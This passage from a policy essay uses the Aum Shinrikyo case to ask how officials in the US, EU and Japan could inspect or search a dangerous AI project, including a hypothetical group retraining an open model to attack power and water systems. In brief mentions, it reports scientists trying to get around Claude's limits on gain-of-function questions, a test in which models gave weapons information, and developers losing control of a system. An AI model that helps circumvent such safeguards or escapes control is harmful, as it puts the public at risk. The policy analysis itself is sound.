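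Developers can also argue that a duty to publish information is compelled speech. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. He saw it as a way to give consumers information about a product, according to *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

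The company has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the appeal judges apply the strictest test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI. The lower court's reasoning makes this worst case for regulators look unlikely. But the argument that disclosure informs consumers would fit less well if a state demanded safety reports from a group that sold nothing.

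### Trade secrets

SpaceXAI also argues that publishing details of its data would destroy valuable trade secrets. Trade-secret law protects confidential business information from theft and misuse. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

Trade secrecy gives AI developers a stronger argument against publishing information than against letting officials inspect it. California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish, but they must describe the nature of what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The European Union's AI Act requires officials to keep business secrets confidential, but it does not let a company refuse to hand them over. An owner also cannot block a search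 warrant by calling the files a trade secret, although a court may limit who sees them.

### Warrants for inspecting a business

A safety inspector in the United States often needs a warrant too. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector visited a plumbing and electrical firm in Pocatello, Idaho. He had received no complaint about the firm, which had come up in his agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant and turned the inspector away because he had none.

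The justices agreed with Barlow, but they made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. An inspector needs to show only that he chose the business under reasonable standards set by legislators or his agency, even if he has no evidence that it broke the law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. The justices added that employees remained free to report violations to the government.

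Closely regulated trades have less protection from warrantless inspections. Certain laws let inspectors enter gun dealers' and liquor sellers' premises without a warrant. In 1981 the Supreme Court extended this treatment to stone quarries because the rules for them were thorough and regular, even though quarries had no long history of federal supervision. But in 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance on inspecting hotel records because hotel owners had no chance to get a neutral review before complying. The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, as Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains.

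It is still unclear which ordinary businesses count as closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit (2024) told a lower court to decide whether the kennel trade does, in a case about Kansas rules that require kennel owners to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival.

Very few American rules cover AI development, so it is probably closer to hotels than to guns. A more basic problem is that the easier kind of warrant enforces an inspection scheme that legislators have already created, and no federal law creates one for AI models. If Congress created one, the quarry case suggests that courts would not require decades of prior regulation.

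Officials cannot use an administrative inspection warrant, which requires weaker evidence, to get around the rules for criminal searches. In May 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy's *Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. The government needed the stronger evidence that a criminal warrant requires.

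### Research, open models and small developers

AI laws do not apply to some projects, so those projects do not need to claim a right. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development on any model before it reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork required by the EU's AI Act, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Under 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A group could therefore download a powerful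 model and retrain it for a harmful purpose while staying well below that threshold.

American thresholds are higher. SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses similar limits. These limits leave out university laboratories and start-ups but cover the companies that train the most capable models. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a group is. Even on the Senate staff's highest estimate, Aum's assets grew by less than $200 million a year on average, so it would probably have fallen below the revenue limit.

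Japan has no such threshold because its AI law imposes few duties on anyone. The AI promotion act that the Diet passed in May 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance or advice. As passed, it includes no penalties and gives officials no power to enter premises.

### What officials can do in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest AI-specific powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*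 (2026).

The AI Office normally starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate the model if the answer is inadequate. Article 92 lets it demand access to the model through its online interface, or to its source code. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview company staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But the Act's articles on investigating general-purpose models do not provide for entering a building.

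The Office sent its first requests in August 2026, probably on the 24th. That date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents providers and he describes the letters in detail. One set of questions concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

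*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission has limited means of checking these declarations. Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

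The American states rely mainly on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires transparency.

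The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of its sponsors is rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

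An earlier draft would have given independent auditors full access to large developers' records, staff and systems every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Even that version applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### A small, secretive group: who could go in?

Suppose twenty people live and work in a former warehouse in California. They have registered as a church and sell nothing. They have downloaded a powerful open model and are retraining it, mostly on rented computers, to break into the systems that control power and water supplies. They do not plan to release the retrained model. Neighbours complain about noise and odd wiring, and one member's parents cannot reach her.

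| Official | Possible grounds | Would this reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or building inspector | Unsafe wiring, with consent or an inspection warrant | No, but the inspector could report evidence of a crime in plain view |
| Workplace-safety inspector | Hazards to employees, if the group employs anyone | No |
| IRS | Doubts about the church's tax status, under section 7611 | Only indirectly, through financial records |
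| California attorney general | SB 53 | Probably not, because the group is too small |
| Federal AI officials | Voluntary cooperation | Only if the group agreed |
| Police or FBI | Evidence of a crime, with a criminal warrant | Yes |

Only the police or the FBI could lawfully search the computers without consent, and they would need a judge to agree that the evidence pointed to a crime. That would be difficult at first, because no federal law makes it a crime just to train a dangerous model. Japanese prosecutors faced a similar problem with sarin in 1994. If members tried the model on a real power company's network, or agreed to attack one, investigators could use the federal computer crime law, which covers attempts and conspiracies. Stolen weights or software would also give them grounds for a search.

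The best evidence would probably come from outside the building. A member could go to the FBI, since a group's secrecy rules cannot lawfully stop anyone from reporting a crime. Investigators could also seek records from the company renting out the computers. Under the Stored Communications Act, they can obtain some customer records with a court order based on specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. That standard is lower than the one for a search warrant, which they would need to read the group's stored files.

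If the police had good reason to think that someone was holding the missing member by force and that she was in immediate danger, they could enter without a warrant to help her. They could not then search the computers freely, but they could use what they saw to apply for a warrant. If she came to the door and said she was happy there, they would have to leave.

In the EU, the AI Office would probably have no authority over the same group, because the group has not put a model on the market and its retraining used too little compute. Prosecutors might still be able to act under ordinary criminal law. A 2013 directive on cyberattacks requires most member states to punish people who make programs designed mainly for hacking, if they intend them to be used that way. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a retrained model counts as such a program, but they would not have to wait for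 an attack.

Japanese officials could offer the group guidance under the AI law but could not punish it for ignoring that guidance. They could not enter its premises without its consent, even if it were a religious corporation, and the police would need a warrant based on an ordinary offence. Creating computer viruses has been a crime in Japan since 2011, so the police might be able to get a warrant if the group used the model to write malicious software.

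## Which lessons of the Aum case apply to AI projects?

Writers on AI often cite Aum as an example of a group that would have killed as many people as it could. Most ask whether AI would have made it deadlier, and few discuss why the police did not stop it. The police failures matter more to officials who enforce rules on AI projects, but how urgently those officials should act depends partly on whether AI helps a group like Aum.

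### How writers on AI have used Aum

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its chapter on malicious use with the subway attack. It argues that when many people have a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and reasons that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to that number. If AI assistants gave far more people the skill, the risk would grow by the same factor.

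The proportion is the weak point because it holds only if newly capable people would be as likely to attack as the existing experts. Hendrycks and his co-authors also say that Aum attacked the subway to bring about the end of the world, but leave out the police search that Asahara was expecting. A group that attacks partly because the police are coming poses a different problem from one that would have attacked anyway.

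*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, makes a similar point. It describes Aum as having "limited expertise" and concludes that groups like it could do far more damage with AI guidance.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, which seldom go together, and he treats Aum as a rare exception. People with the training to release a plague usually have good careers and stable temperaments. AI could give that ability to an angry, undisciplined person who would never have acquired it otherwise. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

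Aum fits this argument imperfectly. Its leaders recruited science students and a doctor who had no wish to kill anyone, and gave them the motive afterwards. So ability and motive can meet without AI, if a leader has a persuasive doctrine and a few years to teach it. (Amodei also calls Seiichi Endo the leader of Aum. Endo ran the biological work under Asahara, but the slip does not affect the argument.)

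The newest contribution is a November 2026 article by Marshall and Juelich on the website War on the Rocks. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Zavtra (2026), law-enforcement and security specialists had repeatedly told them that the danger must be exaggerated, because Aum had money, scientists and a will to kill, and its biological weapons still failed. Marshall and Juelich reply that Aum's experts may have lacked the particular knowledge they needed, and that secrecy and the way the group worked kept members from using what they did know. They therefore see Aum's failure as weak evidence that another group would fail.

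### Does Aum show how hard mass killing is?

The sceptics have a respectable case. Peter Bergen, a terrorism specialist writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), points out that Aum had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but killed 13 people on crowded underground trains. The Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and a population to tax, but produced only weak mustard gas. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the government scientist who posted anthrax in 2001 killed.

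*A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, a University of Maryland paper, notes that after those two cases several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no attack on that scale has happened. One reason, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, is that terrorist groups work under pressure and cannot risk failure, so they tend to choose guns, bombs and vehicles, which are cheap and reliable.

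Bleek found in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not discourage Aum. The subway death toll is a poor measure of what the group could do, because members had already destroyed their purer sarin. Sceptics of Aum's capabilities have a stronger case on biological weapons. The group spent money and effort on them for years, and they appear to have caused no casualties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

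What AI would change depends on why those weapons failed. An article republished by the philanthropy website Giving Compass attributes the failure partly to a gap in knowledge, which an AI system might have filled. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera says she thinks the main obstacle was a lack of the practical skill that biologists acquire over years of lab work under experienced colleagues. If she is right, today's AI would have helped Aum less, though she expects laboratory robots to weaken this barrier eventually. One reader with laboratory experience replied that she exaggerated the difficulty, and called Aum a case of "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat.

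If Marshall and Juelich are right about secrecy, AI might also help a member by answering questions he could not ask his colleagues without breaking the leader's rules. That is speculation, but the other explanations rest on thin evidence too, since Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make weapons of this kind, and Aum's is one of them.

Most qualified people don't want to attack anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei accepts that many violent people might never choose a biological weapon, because it takes months of patience and could infect them. He thinks this is weak protection, because only one person among millions needs to have the motive.

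Bergen himself ends up worried. One of his reasons, that the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians, is weak because company heads can also be wrong or self-interested. His better evidence is that terrorists already use AI. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, who had used it to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that a violent group will adopt the technology when it is easy to use.

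None of this shows how many people a future group like Aum could kill. But the kidnapping of the inn owner gave police enough reason to enter Aum's compound in Kamikuishiki in 1994, whatever they believed about weapons. The lessons below therefore do not depend on the most alarming forecasts, although those forecasts do affect how much a country should spend or give up to apply them.

### Define precursor offences before they are needed

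Japan made producing sarin a crime only after the subway attack. The Diet could act within weeks partly because sarin has almost no peaceful use and a laboratory can identify it.

Lawmakers would find an AI model much harder to define, because the same model may help one person develop a vaccine and another make a pathogen. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five foreign scientists had tried to get around the limits on what its model Claude will say about "gain of function" research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious. According to Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026), the company closed their accounts but noted that their motives may not have been sinister. A law against asking such questions would have made all five criminals, even if their motives were innocent.

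A ban on possessing a dangerous model would also be too broad. Bergen describes a test in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance". If possessing such a model were an offence, ordinary users of more than half the models tested might be breaking the law.

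A workable offence would have to combine an act with an intention, such as retraining a model to disable power stations while planning to use it or give it to someone who will. But Japan's offence of preparing for murder also required both, and the need to prove intent limited its use in 1994. An offence that requires intent would also miss reckless developers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes a biological model in the hope of saving lives, making it available to anyone who wants a weapon.

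Lawmakers could avoid the problem of intent by punishing concealment. Developers would have to report certain kinds of work to a regulator, and hiding it would be a crime. The police would then have grounds for a warrant before anyone was hurt. The law would also create paperwork for many harmless projects, and some honest people would break it because they did not know it applied to them.

No such offence exists in the United States, the European Union or Japan, where the nearest laws concern hacking and computer viruses.

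### Give one body power across jurisdictions

The National Police Agency learned of Aum's chemical purchases in August 1994 but did not hear about the dead plants near Kamikuishiki until late September.

An AI project can spread across jurisdictions more easily than Aum did. Its members might live in one country, rent computers in another and retrain a model from a third, without carrying anything across a border. The United States is better placed to investigate than Japan was, because the FBI can pursue federal crimes in any state. It is weaker on regulation, which it leaves mostly to individual states. The EU divides supervision between its AI Office and national authorities.

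Central power alone would not have enabled the authorities to explain the 1993 fumes in Tokyo. A central body would also need reports from other agencies, rules on what to report and how soon, and staff who could tell when an odd report about computers mattered.

Such a body might also outlive its purpose or look for new work to justify its existence, as the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) had an incentive to do when it tried to ban Aum. An agency with power over AI projects should have to justify itself regularly to outsiders, as the PSIA must to the commission that decides whether to renew its surveillance.

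### Judge a group by its conduct

In both the Sakamoto and Matsumoto cases, detectives seem to have been influenced more by the type of suspect than by what the suspect had done. They were slow to suspect a religious group in the Sakamoto case, and in Matsumoto they soon suspected a man who had household chemicals.

Labels such as "church", "university", "start-up" and "safety laboratory" might mislead officials about an AI project. *Unethical Research* (2016), an early paper on who might deliberately build harmful AI, lists doomsday cults alongside armies, governments, corporations, criminals and depressed people. It also includes AI safety researchers who might build something dangerous to justify their funding. The list is too long to help officials pick suspects, but it makes a fair case that no label should put a project beyond suspicion.

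Belief is an equally poor guide to who is dangerous. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. It also describes an April 2026 attack in which a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The suspect had told a podcast beforehand that AI would probably end the human race. Several heads of AI companies have expressed similar fears, so that opinion could not have singled him out. His manifesto, which listed people to kill, was a clearer sign of danger.

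Warning signs in an AI project would include threats against people who leave, stolen model weights, false names on contracts for computing time, and tests against other people's systems. Secrecy alone is weaker evidence, because most companies hide their work from competitors.

Existing AI laws rely heavily on categories, such as scientific research or a company's revenue. These categories are easy to apply and spare small firms a lot of work. They would be a mistake only if officials assumed that exempt projects were safe, much as the PSIA treated religious groups as outside its responsibility. Ordinary criminal law still applies to everyone's conduct.

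### Set in advance what evidence justifies a search

Nagano police had a warrant for Yoshiyuki Kono's house within a day. Senior officers put off a search of Aum on 15 December 1994, apparently without settling how much more evidence they needed.

Police, prosecutors and technical experts could agree on written criteria for AI projects before any case arose. One criterion might be an insider's account of plans for an attack, supported by a computer-rental company's records, and another might be evidence that a group had tried its model on a real hospital or power company. Once a project met a criterion, officials would have a fixed number of days to apply for a warrant or record why they had not. Judges would apply the same standard as before, but someone would notice if officials asked for more evidence against a church than against a private citizen.

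Rules written in advance may turn out to be the wrong ones. Amodei says Anthropic learned this from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules linking its models' abilities to safeguards, when some lines that had seemed important turned out to be "silly in retrospect". He wants governments to begin by requiring transparency and to add narrower rules as clearer evidence of danger appears. Waiting for clearer evidence is sensible for a law that burdens a whole industry, but for a decision about one suspect it comes close to what the NPA did in December 1994. Criteria about conduct, such as theft or threats, would probably go out of date more slowly than criteria about how powerful a model is.

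A checklist could also have been unfair to Kono. The sarin in his pond would by itself have met a reasonable criterion, and detectives kept questioning him even after army chemists advised that he could not have made it. In an AI case, the agreed procedure should include an early opinion from independent experts on whether the suspects had the skill, the model and the computers to do what the police believe they did.

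American law already has half of this idea, since the *Barlow's* ruling allows neutral standards to justify a safety inspection, but Congress has written no such standards for AI. The EU's AI Act does not provide for entering the buildings of general-purpose AI developers.

### Join up complaints from insiders and families

Nobody combined the complaints about Aum that families, neighbours and lawyers had made to different police forces.

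Today some of the best warnings would reach companies first. An AI company can see what users ask, a firm that rents out computing power can see how much a customer buys, and a DNA manufacturer can see what a laboratory orders, but none of them would hear from a member's parents. When Anthropic closed the five scientists' accounts, it could no longer monitor them, and a person with worse motives could have moved to another company or downloaded a model to use in private.

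Companies can pass on warning signs only if they look for them. Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order genetic material filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required suppliers to screen their orders, and nothing required AI companies to keep the filters that block questions about biological weapons. These filters account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

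Former members are likely to be the best source of information on a closed group, as Juelich's interviews with people who had left Boko Haram suggest. They need somewhere to report what they know while the group is still active. The EU's whistleblower channel and California's incident reports would not connect a parent's call to a local police station with an employee's report to a regulator.

A shared file of complaints would collect many mistaken and malicious reports. Aum itself accused its neighbours of releasing sarin. A parent who objects to an adult child's religion may call it kidnapping, and a dismissed employee may have a grudge. The file should record alleged acts, such as confinement or theft, and leave out opinions about the group's beliefs. Somebody should check each entry and delete any that prove false.

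### Keep planned searches secret

Warnings in 1990 and January 1995 gave Aum time to remove evidence, and in March 1995 it needed only about two days to carry out an attack.

An AI group would need much less time than Aum to put its work out of reach. It could copy a model to another country within hours, or destroy the encryption keys that investigators would need to read its files. Officers would have to secure the premises, the members' own devices and any rented computers at almost the same time. To do that, they would have to tell the rental company beforehand, and its staff might include a sympathiser, as the Tokyo police did.

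The law mostly allows authorities to investigate without warning, although American tax officials must notify a church before examining its records, and the EU's AI Office normally begins with a written request. Advance notice is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but it would be a serious mistake with a group that might flee or attack.

Secrecy can also harm innocent people. In the summer and autumn of 1994, the NPA kept quiet about its evidence against Aum while the public went on believing that Kono had poisoned his neighbours. Officials could have said that he was no longer a suspect without naming anybody else, so a rule requiring police to promptly clear anyone they have publicly suspected would not have endangered the search.

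### What earlier action can cost

Kono's case shows how an ordinary investigation can go wrong when the police are under pressure to act. A failed search of an AI project could do similar harm to a researcher. Reporters would probably be unable to check whether the seized files were dangerous, and people would associate the researcher with words such as "bioweapon" for years.

Governments also make this mistake on a larger scale. Bergen recalls that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because defectors had made false claims about weapons of mass destruction. He says the war and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, and 4,418 American service members also died. Insiders can lie, and officials who are already afraid are more likely to believe them. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, such as the soil test at Kamikuishiki, which put almost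 no burden on anybody.

Japan's suppression of religions before 1945 is a warning that security laws can be extended to new targets. The police first used the Peace Preservation Law against communists and then against religious groups such as Omoto. A law against dangerous AI projects could similarly be used against people who publish models on principle or campaigners who say that AI will kill everyone. Abrams thinks that apocalyptic language may be encouraging violence, and she asks industry leaders to be more careful with it. A frightened government might go much further and have the police keep files on people who use such language.

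Watching believers is also a bad way to find criminals. Most members of Aum knew nothing about the sarin, and many ordinary Buddhists share some version of the ideas that Asahara distorted. Police who concentrated on doctrine would have collected thousands of names and might still have missed the chemical purchases. The doctrine of *poa* did matter, but police should have acted on it when somebody had disappeared and its teachers were the obvious suspects.

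### Where the comparison fails

Aum committed many ordinary crimes, which gave the police many lawful grounds to investigate it. An AI project might pay its rent, treat its members well and break no law until its model harmed somebody. Firm enforcement of ordinary laws would probably have been enough against Aum, but it would achieve nothing against such a project. This is the strongest argument for a duty to report certain work, despite its drawbacks.

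Aum's leaders also meant to kill, whereas the people behind a dangerous AI project may be trying to cure diseases or get ahead of a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how developers could lose control of a system by automating their research faster than their safeguards allow. In such a case, a defector would have no murderous plan to reveal, and an insider might not realise there was anything to report.

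Seizing the evidence would also achieve less than it did with Aum. Nobody could use Aum's chemicals once police had taken them, but officers who seize one copy of a model's weights cannot know whether there are others. A search would still be worthwhile because it could identify the people involved and provide evidence for a trial. But the arrests would matter more than the seizure, and someone who had kept a copy could bring the danger back years later.

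This loss of control is less of a problem for models that companies run on their own computers. Users of Claude do not have its weights, so Anthropic can cut off their access immediately, whereas a chemical supplier could not stop Aum from using chemicals it had already delivered. The problem is worst for models that anyone can download and for stolen weights.

AI projects can also be harder for outsiders to notice than Aum's weapons work was. Kamikuishiki had large buildings, fumes and angry neighbours. The sites where companies train the largest models are at least as conspicuous, since they need enormous amounts of electricity, cooling and specialised chips, but retraining an existing model takes far less. Bergen notes that the hardware for some biological design tools costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a group with a small part of Aum's money could afford. It would fit in an ordinary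 room without disturbing the neighbours.
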